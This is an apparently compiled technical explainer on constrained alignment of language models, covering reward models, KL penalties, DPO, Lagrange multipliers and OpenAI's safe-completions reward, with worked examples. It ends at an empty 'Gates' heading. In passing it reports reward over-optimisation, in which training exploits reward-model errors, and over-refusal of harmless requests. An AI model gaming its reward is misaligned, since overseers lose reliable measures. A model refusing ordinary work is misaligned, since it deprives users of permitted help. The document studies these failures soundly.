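# Constrained alignment of language models: safety, preference and length limits compared with reward-based training

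## What reward-based training optimises and what a constraint adds

Constrained alignment is a family of methods for adjusting how a language model behaves after its initial training. The developer chooses one quantity to maximise or minimise and sets explicit limits on others, such as the harm in the model's answers or the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) it uses to produce them. These methods grew out of reward-based alignment, in which the developer trains the model to maximise a single numerical reward. Most of the direct evidence on constrained alignment comes from models of roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind commercial assistants.

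### From predicting text to scoring it

A language model takes a prompt *x* and assigns a probability π(*y*|*x*) to every possible response *y*. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as a map from prompts to distributions over responses. The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training shifts probability from some responses to others, and a limit on harm or length constrains the resulting distribution.

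Initial training on a large body of text produces a model that continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this by prompting the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model outputs George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about governors, an executive order and scraps of web-page data. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, outputs the name and the dates of the presidency and stops. The first step towards that behaviour is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token. The resulting model usually serves as the reference model, π_ref, and later training should not move too far from it.

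Supervised fine-tuning needs somebody to write the good response. It is often easier to ask people which of two responses is better, and that is where the reward model comes in. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that each response has a hidden score *r* and that the chance of a person preferring *y*₁ to *y*₂ depends only on the gap between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

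A gap of one point means people pick the higher-scoring response about 73 percent of the time, and two points about 88 percent. To fit the scores, developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number, and minimise −log σ(*r*(*x*,*y*_w) − *r*(*x*,*y*_l)) over a set of comparisons, where *y*_w is the preferred response and *y*_l the rejected one.

These scores have no natural zero. Adding five points to every response's score changes none of the predicted comparisons, so the scores rank responses without showing whether a given response is good enough. This doesn't matter when the aim is to maximise the score, but a limit of "at most zero" has no meaning until somebody decides where zero lies. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, set the zero with a second kind of label. Their annotators also mark each response as safe or harmful, and the team trains a cost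 model, which scores harmfulness, to put harmful responses above zero and safe ones below. Huang and colleagues instead require the trained model to beat the reference model's average safety score by a chosen margin, so any constant added to all the scores cancels out.

### The RLHF objective

With a reward model in hand, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) looks for the model that solves

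$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward over the training prompts 𝒟 and the model's own responses. The second is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

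The KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model is zero when both give every response the same probability. It grows quickly when the trained model gives high probability to responses that the reference model would almost never produce. The training algorithm samples responses, scores them, and raises the probability of those with high scores.

The weight β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the reference model. The exact solution is to multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is its reward, and rescale the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives only two answers, the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and the second has a reward two points higher. The second answer's probability rises to 23 percent with β = 2, 45 percent with β = 1 and 86 percent with β = 0.5.

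The KL term is there because the reward model only roughly approximates what people want. Dai and colleagues report that their reward models agreed with the annotators' rankings on 75.7 to 78.1 percent of test pairs. Some of the mismatches reflect disagreement among the annotators, but a strong optimiser will exploit the model's real errors. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the KL term keeps the language model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. When the term is too weak, the usual result is over-optimisation, which Lambert describes as the reward continuing to rise while the quality of the answers peaks and then declines. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the gap between training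 on the true reward and training on a flawed one grows exponentially with the size of the flaw and with 1/β.

Ordinary RLHF already contains something like a constraint. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also write the RLHF problem as maximising reward subject to a KL divergence of at most ε, with β as the multiplier on that limit.

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also lists answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding, and rubrics, where a language model judges a response against several written criteria and the results are combined into one score. Most RLHF in 2026 still uses the KL penalty, but the reward is harder to exploit where a program checks the answer, and Lambert notes that several teams training reasoning models have dropped the penalty.

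Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues turn the exact solution around, so that the reward becomes β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other, which leaves a loss on the language model itself:

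$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster.

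### Why one score is awkward

Reward-based training relies on a single number to rank responses. Dai and colleagues give an example where this fails. A user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, which makes it safer. The other follows the instruction more completely and is better structured, which makes it more helpful. An annotator who has to pick one winner must decide how much helpfulness is worth how much harm, and annotators decide this differently. When asked for one overall preference, they agreed with each other 61.7 percent of the time. When asked separate questions, they agreed 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety. Separating the questions improved agreement modestly, but plenty of disagreement remained that had nothing to do with mixing the two criteria.

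The same confusion appears in public datasets. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a pair from HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of comparisons, in which the model refuses to give out a senator's home address and the refusal is labelled the worse response. Training on this pair teaches a model to comply. Separate safety rankings have a different problem, because the safer of two responses may still be unsafe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, an automatic filter judged 82 percent of the preferred responses unsafe. Across the two datasets, only 12 percent of pairs had a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. A threshold makes it possible to mark both responses in a pair as unacceptable, which a ranking does not.

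Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, compared training on one combined label for helpfulness and harmlessness with training on a separate label for each. Training Alpaca2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the combined label produced a model that beat the original on harmlessness in 88.6 percent of comparisons and on helpfulness in 84.3 percent. Separate labels raised these figures to 94.0 and 87.4 percent. On Alpaca1, an older model, they raised the harmlessness figure by only 0.4 points. The models with separate labels were also trained with a constrained method, so the comparison cannot show how much the labels alone contributed.

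Separate data do not guarantee a good balance either. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early report from the AI company Anthropic, describes models that had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. Such a model would be very hard to provoke into a harmful answer but would not be much use. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two responses and so never showed the model what an excellent one looked like. Lambert attributes over-refusal, the habit of declining harmless requests, to the developers' choices about data together with the training method, rather than to the method alone. The same is true of constrained training, where a badly chosen limit will also produce a model that refuses too much.

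A developer could score helpfulness and harm separately, then add the scores with a weight on harm. This solves the labelling problem, but the developer must still choose the weight, which sets how much helpfulness makes up for a given amount of harm. Nobody knows the right value in advance.

### Setting a limit instead

A constraint replaces the exchange rate with a level. In general form, the developer solves

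$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c_i(x,y)\big] \le b_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,m$$

where each *c*_i measures something unwanted and *b*_i is its threshold. If the quantity is something wanted, the inequality points the other way. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) states the problem in these terms, with some preferences to optimise and a list of minimum levels for the rest. The arrangement is deliberately lopsided. No amount of extra helpfulness buys permission to exceed the threshold, and a model that is already inside it earns nothing by going further. It is also possible to ask for too much, since two limits may have no model that satisfies both.

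For safety, Dai and colleagues maximise helpfulness while requiring the expected cost to stay at or below a threshold. They wanted every response to score as harmless, but this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average cost instead.

To limit length, *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) maximises the reward for correct answers while keeping the average response within *B* tokens. The limit applies to the average because olympiad problems need more room than simple arithmetic. With *B* set to 2,000, as in one of the paper's runs, a model could use 500 tokens on one question and 3,500 on the next and still meet the budget. A developer can work out a token budget from speed and computing costs before training starts, but choosing a threshold on a cost model's score may take as much trial and error as choosing a weight.

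Unlike DPO, a preference constraint requires a minimum likelihood for the preferred answer. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) applies this to a model that can use outside tools. For each query, the model must answer directly, ask a follow-up question, report that the tool it needs is missing, or call a tool. The log-probability per token of the correct behaviour must reach one threshold, and that of each of the three wrong behaviours must stay below another.

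Hounie and colleagues minimise the KL divergence from a reference model that already calls tools well, instead of maximising a reward, and set the preferences as limits. For safety, they start with a helpful but unsafe model and stay as close to it as possible while requiring the probability of a refusal to be high enough on every harmful prompt and low enough on every harmless one. The second limit directly addresses over-refusal. Developers can therefore treat closeness to the reference model as a penalty, a limit or the objective, depending on what they most want to keep.

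Stating the limit leaves open how training enforces it, exactly what it bounds, and what must be given up to meet it. To enforce it, the developer can fix a penalty weight in advance, use a multiplier that rises and falls with the violation, or give each training example its own multiplier.

A limit usually covers less than its name suggests. When it applies to an average score, very safe answers can offset harmful ones, and the score itself contains errors. Dai and colleagues' cost models correctly distinguished safe from harmful responses in 84.5 to 95.6 percent of test cases, depending on the round, so a model can satisfy the limit and still do harm that the score misses.

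Keeping a model within a limit can make it perform worse in other ways. A model that refuses every request meets any limit on harm, so meeting such a limit means little unless we also know how helpful the model is and how often it refuses harmless requests.

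## When a constraint and a weighted reward give the same model

When the objective includes a KL penalty and the only constraint is a limit on average cost, a developer can get exactly the constrained solution by subtracting the right multiple of the cost from the reward. But that multiple depends on the reward model, the reference model and the KL coefficient β. For some other kinds of limit, no single multiple works.

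### Turning a limit into a weight

Suppose the developer wants to maximise E[*r*] − β KL(π‖π_ref) while keeping the average cost E[*c*] at or below *b*. The Lagrangian puts the objective and the limit into one expression, with a multiplier λ ≥ 0 as the price of each unit of cost above the threshold:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-b\big) = \mathbb{E}[r-\lambda c] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda b$$

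For a fixed λ the last term is a constant, so maximising *L* is ordinary RLHF with the reward *r* − λ*c*. The solution has the usual exponential form:

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here *Z*_λ(*x*) makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. To check that no other distribution does better, put π_λ into the definition of the KL divergence and rearrange:

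$$\mathbb{E}[r-\lambda c] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_\lambda(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\lambda)$$

Only the final term depends on π. It is zero when π equals π_λ and negative otherwise.

That leaves the choice of λ. Raising it moves probability from high-cost responses to low-cost ones, and the mean cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost within each prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. If the model already meets the limit at λ = 0, then λ* = 0. Otherwise the developer raises λ until the mean cost equals *b*, and that value is λ*. Now compare π_λ* with any other model π that stays within the limit:

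$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; L(\pi,\lambda^*) \;\le\; L(\pi_{\lambda^*},\lambda^*) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\lambda^*}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\lambda^*}\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first inequality holds because a model within the limit incurs no penalty, and the second because π_λ* maximises *L*. The equality holds because either λ* is zero or the mean cost is exactly *b*. So training with the fixed weight λ* solves the constrained problem exactly.

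The argument needs at least one model whose mean cost is strictly below *b* (Slater's condition), because otherwise there may be no finite λ that brings the cost down far enough. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, point out that this condition is usually easy to meet for safety, since a model that refuses anything doubtful meets it. The argument also assumes that training can choose any distribution over responses. Because the formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, a response with probability zero under that model stays at zero whatever the weight.

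Huang and colleagues work with the dual function, which is the highest value of the Lagrangian at each λ. In the notation used here it is

$$D(\lambda) = \lambda b + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_\lambda(x)]$$

This function is convex. Its slope is *b* minus the mean cost of π_λ, and it reaches its minimum over λ ≥ 0 at λ*, so a developer can estimate λ* before training the model. With several limits, each has its own multiplier. The best set of multipliers is unique unless some weighted combination of the cost scores depends only on the prompt, in which case two limits may partly measure the same thing.

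Conversely, a model trained with a fixed weight is the best among all models whose mean cost is no higher than its own, so every weight corresponds to a threshold, even if nobody has calculated it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that a fixed KL penalty likewise corresponds to a limit on the KL divergence, set at the value the trained model reaches.

Huang and colleagues show that the same two steps, finding the multiplier and then training with it, work for a wider family of distance measures, not only the KL divergence. But the exponential form is specific to KL. Because exp((*r* − λ*c*)/β) is the product of exp(*r*/β) and exp(−λ*c*/β), a developer can train for reward first and then safety, or the reverse, and in theory get the same model. Wachi and colleagues note that this factorisation fails for other divergences.

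### A worked example

Suppose β = 1 and a model can answer a prompt in three ways that are equally likely under the reference model. A refusal has reward 0 and cost −1. A cautious answer has reward 1 and cost 0. A harmful full answer has reward 2 and cost 1. The table shows the result of training at different weights on cost. The last column gives the mean cost if every reward is doubled.

| Weight λ | Refusal | Cautious answer | Harmful answer | Mean reward | Mean cost | Mean cost, rewards doubled |
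|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 1.32 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.68 | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.42 | −0.58 | 0.00 |

Without a constraint, the model gives the harmful answer two thirds of the time. If the developer requires a mean cost of at most 0, the solution is λ* = 1. Each response then has a probability of one third, and the mean reward falls from 1.58 to 1. A weight of 2 is too high for this limit and produces a model that refuses two thirds of the time.

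Doubling all the rewards while keeping the weight at 1 raises the mean cost back to 0.58, the same as with the old rewards and no penalty. This could happen by accident when a developer replaces one reward model with another, since their scales can differ. A developer who had set the limit instead would get λ* = 2 and the same three equal probabilities as before. The same limit still works after the rewards change, but the weight has to be reset. The multiplier is the rate at which the objective improves as the limit loosens, and in this example larger rewards raise that rate. It doubles only because the limit is 0. For a limit of 0.32, the correct weight in the table rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

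Changing the reference model has a similar effect. Suppose the rewards are the original ones, but the reference model assigns a probability of 0.1 to the refusal, 0.3 to the cautious answer and 0.6 to the harmful answer. With a weight of 1, the trained model has the same probabilities as the reference model and a mean cost of 0.5. The weight must now be about 1.9 to meet the limit.

A threshold can also change meaning if the scale of the cost model changes. If a new cost model gives scores twice as large, a limit of 0 means the same as before, but a limit of 0.3 becomes twice as strict. A token budget keeps its meaning as long as the tokenizer stays the same.

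The example also shows why some model must have a mean cost strictly below the limit. With a threshold of −1, the only solution is a model that always refuses. No finite weight produces that model, because any finite weight leaves a little probability on the other two responses (at λ = 4 the mean cost is about −0.95). When some model is strictly below the limit, Wachi and colleagues give an upper bound on λ*, which is the gap between that model's objective and the best objective, divided by the model's safety margin. In the original example, the best objective is 1, and always refusing has an objective of −1.10 and a margin of 1, so the bound is 2.10, about twice the true value.

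### Without a KL penalty

Besides keeping the model near its starting point, the KL term ensures that each weight has exactly one best distribution, which changes smoothly as the weight changes. Without it, the model always gives whichever response has the highest *r* − λ*c*. In the example, these scores are λ for the refusal, 1 for the cautious answer and 2 − λ for the harmful one. The model therefore always gives the harmful answer when λ is below 1 and always refuses when λ is above 1. At exactly 1 all three responses tie, so a model that meets the limit gets the same weighted reward as one that does not.

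Sometimes the best model within the limit has to be a mixture. If the cautious answer has a reward of 0.8 instead of 1, the highest mean reward at a mean cost of 0 comes from refusing half the time and giving the harmful answer the other half. At λ = 1 this mixture ties with always refusing and with always giving the harmful answer. (It is also a strange idea of safety, but a limit on the average permits it.)

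Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same failure in a non-language task. An agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. The agent can solve this problem by choosing between the available moves with a coin toss. The two requirements can instead be replaced with rewards, so that time at the base earns 1 and time in each region earns a fixed weight. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent goes to that region and never leaves. If both equal 1, every behaviour earns the same reward.

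This is also a problem for methods that adjust the weight during training, because at each moment they too are maximising a weighted reward. In the agent's case, the weights rise and fall and the behaviour switches back and forth. The behaviour meets the requirements over time, but no single policy along the way does. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continuing to update the weights while the agent is in use, but a language model's developer normally wants to stop training and release one model.

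A small KL penalty removes the ties but leaves the result very sensitive to the weight. With β = 0.1 in the original example, the correct weight is still 1, but a weight of 0.9 gives a mean cost of 0.58, the same as a weight of 0 with β = 1. Teams that train without the KL penalty cannot rely on the equivalence above.

### When the model is a neural network

The derivation assumes that the model can be any distribution. The set of all distributions is convex, because mixing two distributions gives another one, and an even mix has a mean cost halfway between theirs. A real model is a set of network parameters, and averaging the parameters of two networks does not generally average their behaviour. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* points out that the objective is concave over distributions but not in the parameters.

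*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, gives a one-variable example in which no fixed weight gives the constrained solution. The task is to minimise cos *x*, with *x* between 0 and 90 degrees, while keeping sin *x* at or below a set level. For a level of 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees. The penalised version minimises cos *x* + *w* sin *x* instead. For any weight *w* below 1, its minimum is at 90 degrees, where sin *x* is 1 and far over the limit. For any weight above 1, the minimum is at 0 degrees, where sin *x* is well within the limit but the objective, cos *x*, is at its worst. Even setting *w* to the correct Lagrange multiplier at the solution, about 0.58, leads to 90 degrees. The weighted sum finds only the two ends of the trade-off curve because the curve is concave.

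Tossing a coin between the two ends would meet the limit on average, with a lower average objective than the 30-degree solution (0.5 against 0.87). This is why the problem disappears when the search runs over all distributions. An adjustable multiplier alone doesn't fix the problem. When Ramirez and colleagues tried one, the process oscillated or stopped at one end until they damped the multiplier's updates. With damping, they recovered the right answer at every level they tried. Damping the updates is equivalent to using an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a term for violations.

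How much this matters for language models depends on how closely a network can approximate any distribution. The relevant quantity is the duality gap, the difference between the best objective within the limit and the minimum of the dual function. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the gap is zero when the agent can follow any policy, and close to zero when the family of policies is rich enough. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to write database queries under constraints, has a similar result, in which the gap depends on how far the distributions the network can represent fall short of the set of all distributions. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) bounds the gap in the same way.

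These results are reassuring for large networks, though the shortfall in a real one is hard to measure. The experimental evidence for a single average limit is fairly good. Huang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model's own responses to calculate multipliers for a range of safety margins. The models they then trained with those multipliers nearly met the margins. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* finds that updating the multiplier repeatedly comes closer to the thresholds than calculating it once in advance.

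### Limits on every prompt

A limit on the average has one multiplier because it is one inequality. If the limit must hold for each prompt separately, there is an inequality for each prompt and a multiplier for each, and the best model becomes

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda^*(x)\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose there are two equally common prompts. One has the three responses from the example, and the other has the same responses with doubled rewards, perhaps because a full answer is much more useful there. A limit of 0 on the average cost gives a single weight of 1.5. As the table shows, the model then refuses the first prompt half the time, with a mean cost of −0.32, and gives the harmful answer to the second half the time, with a mean cost of 0.32. The average is exactly 0. Meeting the limit on each prompt separately takes a weight of 1 on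 the first and 2 on the second. A single weight of 2 would also keep both within the limit, but the model would then refuse the first prompt two thirds of the time, more often than the limit requires.

Sweeping a single weight will not find the right model here. Hounie and colleagues therefore give every training example its own multiplier, which the optimisation adjusts. They also warn that the standard theory does not extend to network parameters, so they use an augmented Lagrangian.

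### Constraints or penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue that when a requirement is non-negotiable, the developer should solve the constrained problem instead of adding a fixed penalty. They object that a penalty may be unable to reach the right solution, that its weight takes a lot of work to find, and that using a weight makes the developer's decision hard to see. The first objection matters least for a single average limit with a KL term, where the theory and the 7-billion-parameter experiment both suggest that a suitable weight exists, but the other two still apply in that case.

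Finding the weight takes trial and error because the number has no meaning by itself. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) notes that weights and thresholds are not simply related, and that the threshold is often much easier to state. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits and may use at most half of its connections. With a penalty, they needed seven training runs to get within one percentage point of the target, while a constrained method can do it in one. But training accuracy was between 99.96 and 100 percent in all seven runs, so a badly chosen weight had almost no effect on it in this easy task.

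It did more damage in their other experiment, which trained a simple classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to reach 70 percent. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, both as penalty weights and as step sizes for an adjustable multiplier. None of the penalty weights hit the target, while 15 of the step sizes did. The constrained classifier was 84 percent accurate, compared with 74 percent for the closest penalised one that met the requirement. The multiplier settled at 1.83, between two of the penalty weights they had tried (1 and 2.15), and they acknowledge that a finer search might have found a weight that worked. Constrained training added about 5 percent to the running time in this experiment and under 2 percent in the other. Both tasks are tiny by the standards of language models, so they are more useful for illustrating the tuning problem than for estimating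 its size.

The training algorithm can also distort a weight's effect. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a toy task in which an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding lava. When the algorithm combined rewards and penalties into one score before comparing attempts, a weight of just 0.01 on lava reduced visits to nearly the minimum, although a developer would have expected such a small weight to do very little. Comparing attempts on each score separately and then combining the results gave much smoother control.

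For the KL-regularised problem, developers who use a weighted reward don't have to guess the right weight. They can train at several weights, plot reward against cost, and pick the model they want. *SURF* (2026) shows that this problem becomes convex when restated in terms of how often the model takes each action in each situation, and that under its assumptions, moving the weight in one direction steadily improves one objective at the expense of the other. Training at different weights then traces the same curve as varying the constraint's threshold. The curve also shows how much reward would be lost under a slightly stricter limit, whereas a single constrained run gives only the local rate, λ*.

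Finding the right weights can take many training runs. Because cost falls as the weight rises, a developer with one limit can narrow the range quickly, and seven runs may be affordable for a small model. But with three limits and five values of each weight, a full grid takes 125 runs. Equal steps in the weight also don't give equal steps along the curve. In the three-response example, raising λ from 0 to 1 lowers the mean cost by 0.58, while raising it from 3 to 4 lowers it by only 0.10. *SURF* chooses weights that spread the models evenly along the curve. A developer who changes the reward model or reference model still has to repeat the search.

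Ramirez and colleagues' last objection concerns accountability. A team that relaxes a threshold has visibly changed the requirement, whereas a team that lowers a penalty weight can describe it as routine tuning. Their example is a language model that is supposed to produce no unsafe responses but ends up producing a few in exchange for slightly more helpful answers, a trade that nobody wrote down. This is a good reason to state a threshold, but it doesn't settle how to train the model. A developer who runs a sweep of penalty weights, publishes a limit and rejects every model that exceeds it is just as accountable as one who uses a multiplier.

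Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit soft preferences and quantities with no natural cut-off, and are often an adequate baseline. They also concede that constrained training can oscillate and that a model that meets its limits on the training data may break them on new data, though penalties don't prevent this any better.

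## Limits written into the reward

A developer can also put the limit inside the reward and leave the rest of the training loop unchanged. OpenAI did this for GPT-5, and Alibaba's Qwen team did it for a small open model. The reward can include safety as one term in a sum, as a factor or check that lowers the reward for unsafe answers, or as points for following written rules.

### Weighted sums

The simplest version is the familiar weighted sum, *R* = *w*_h *h* + *w*_s *s*, where *h* scores helpfulness and *s* scores safety.

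Suppose a user asks how thieves steal modern cars. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI policy that allows only a broad overview of well-known methods in such cases. The table gives invented scores for four possible answers. The weighted sum weights helpfulness at 70 percent and safety at 30 percent. The gate gives the helpfulness score if safety is at least 0.8 and zero otherwise.

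| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Broad overview | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Overview with some working detail | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Full instructions get a higher reward than the broad overview under the weighted sum, because their extra helpfulness outweighs the entire safety score. With the gate, the overview gets the higher reward, since full instructions receive none, however helpful they are.

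Raising the weight on safety fixes this case. If both scores run from 0 to 1 and safety has the larger weight, a completely unsafe answer can never outscore a completely safe one. No fixed weight gives the same guarantee for a raw reward-model score, because that score has no upper bound. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a sum in which safety dominates, for a model that handles images and can ask the user to clarify a request. Rewards borrowed from earlier work included a bonus for short conversations, which discouraged the model from asking questions when a request was risky. The new reward keeps only a small bonus for brevity and deducts points for refusing harmless requests.

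That deduction matters because a large safety weight also magnifies small errors in the safety score. If safety counts nine times as much as helpfulness, a difference of 0.05 in safety outweighs the gap in helpfulness between the bare refusal and the overview. If the safety judge rates refusals slightly safer than overviews, the model will learn to refuse.

A single set of weights may also suit some prompts and not others. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, point out that weighting helpfulness at 90 percent and harmlessness at 10 percent may work well for ordinary requests but lead to risky answers to dangerous ones. Each term added to the reward also adds a weight to tune. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) adds scores for non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness to its main safety reward, and its experiments compare several combinations of the three weights.

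### Products and safe-completions

The same trade-off arises with scores learned from comparisons. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) considers two answers, each compared with a reference answer on two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. People prefer the first answer to the reference 90 percent of the time on each property. They prefer the second only 45 percent of the time on one property but 99 percent on the other. Measured from the reference, the Bradley-Terry scores are 2.2 + 2.2 for the first answer and −0.2 + 4.6 for the second. Both add up to 4.4, so training on the sum treats the two answers as equally good.

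Wang and colleagues transform each score before adding:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Each term is the log of the probability that the answer beats the reference on one property, so the sum is the log of the product of those probabilities. If the judgements are independent, that product is the chance that the answer beats the reference on every property. The product is now 0.81 for the balanced answer and 0.45 for the lopsided one, so with β = 1 training favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8. The transformation also reduces the gain from improving an answer that is already very good. Going from a 99 percent win rate to 99.9 percent multiplies an answer's probability by 10 with raw scores, but only by 1.01 with transformed ones. When Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless, the transformed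 sum gave better results than the raw sum at every strength of the KL penalty.

OpenAI's safe-completions training, which it used for GPT-5, multiplies the two scores directly. Yuan and colleagues describe its aim as maximising helpfulness within the constraints of the safety policy, but the reward itself is

$$r = h \cdot s, \qquad h, s \in [0,1]$$

The formula has no threshold and no multiplier that rises when the model breaks the policy. The safety score *s* is 1 for full compliance, 0 for a severe violation and in between for a borderline one. An answer can get a high helpfulness score *h* by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives.

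When the reward is a product, no amount of helpfulness makes up for a severe violation, but it can still make up for a mild one. A strict limit on every answer would rule out the overview with some working detail, but in the table it scores 0.54, slightly more than the safe overview.

Rewarding good refusals is important because a bare refusal scores only slightly higher than a violation. Suppose the only possible answers are a bare refusal with a reward of 0.1 and full instructions with a reward of 0, and the reference model gives each half the time. With β = 0.1, the trained model still gives the instructions 27 percent of the time. If the refusal includes useful alternatives and scores 0.6, that share falls to about 0.2 percent.

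OpenAI had previously trained models to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. One of these, o3, gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, then refused a more bluntly worded request for the same information. To test the new approach, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and compared them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completions version was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful, and on malicious prompts the difference was more than one point on a four-point scale. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90 percent of its answers safe, against 87 percent for the other version. The reviewers found its answer more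 helpful 53 percent of the time, and the other version's 30 percent of the time.

Safety got slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe, which fits a reward that still gives some credit for mild violations. But the two versions also differed in their supervised fine-tuning, so the product reward may not have caused the decline. The experiment compared safe-completions only with refusal training, so it does not show whether a product works better than a constraint.

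### Gates

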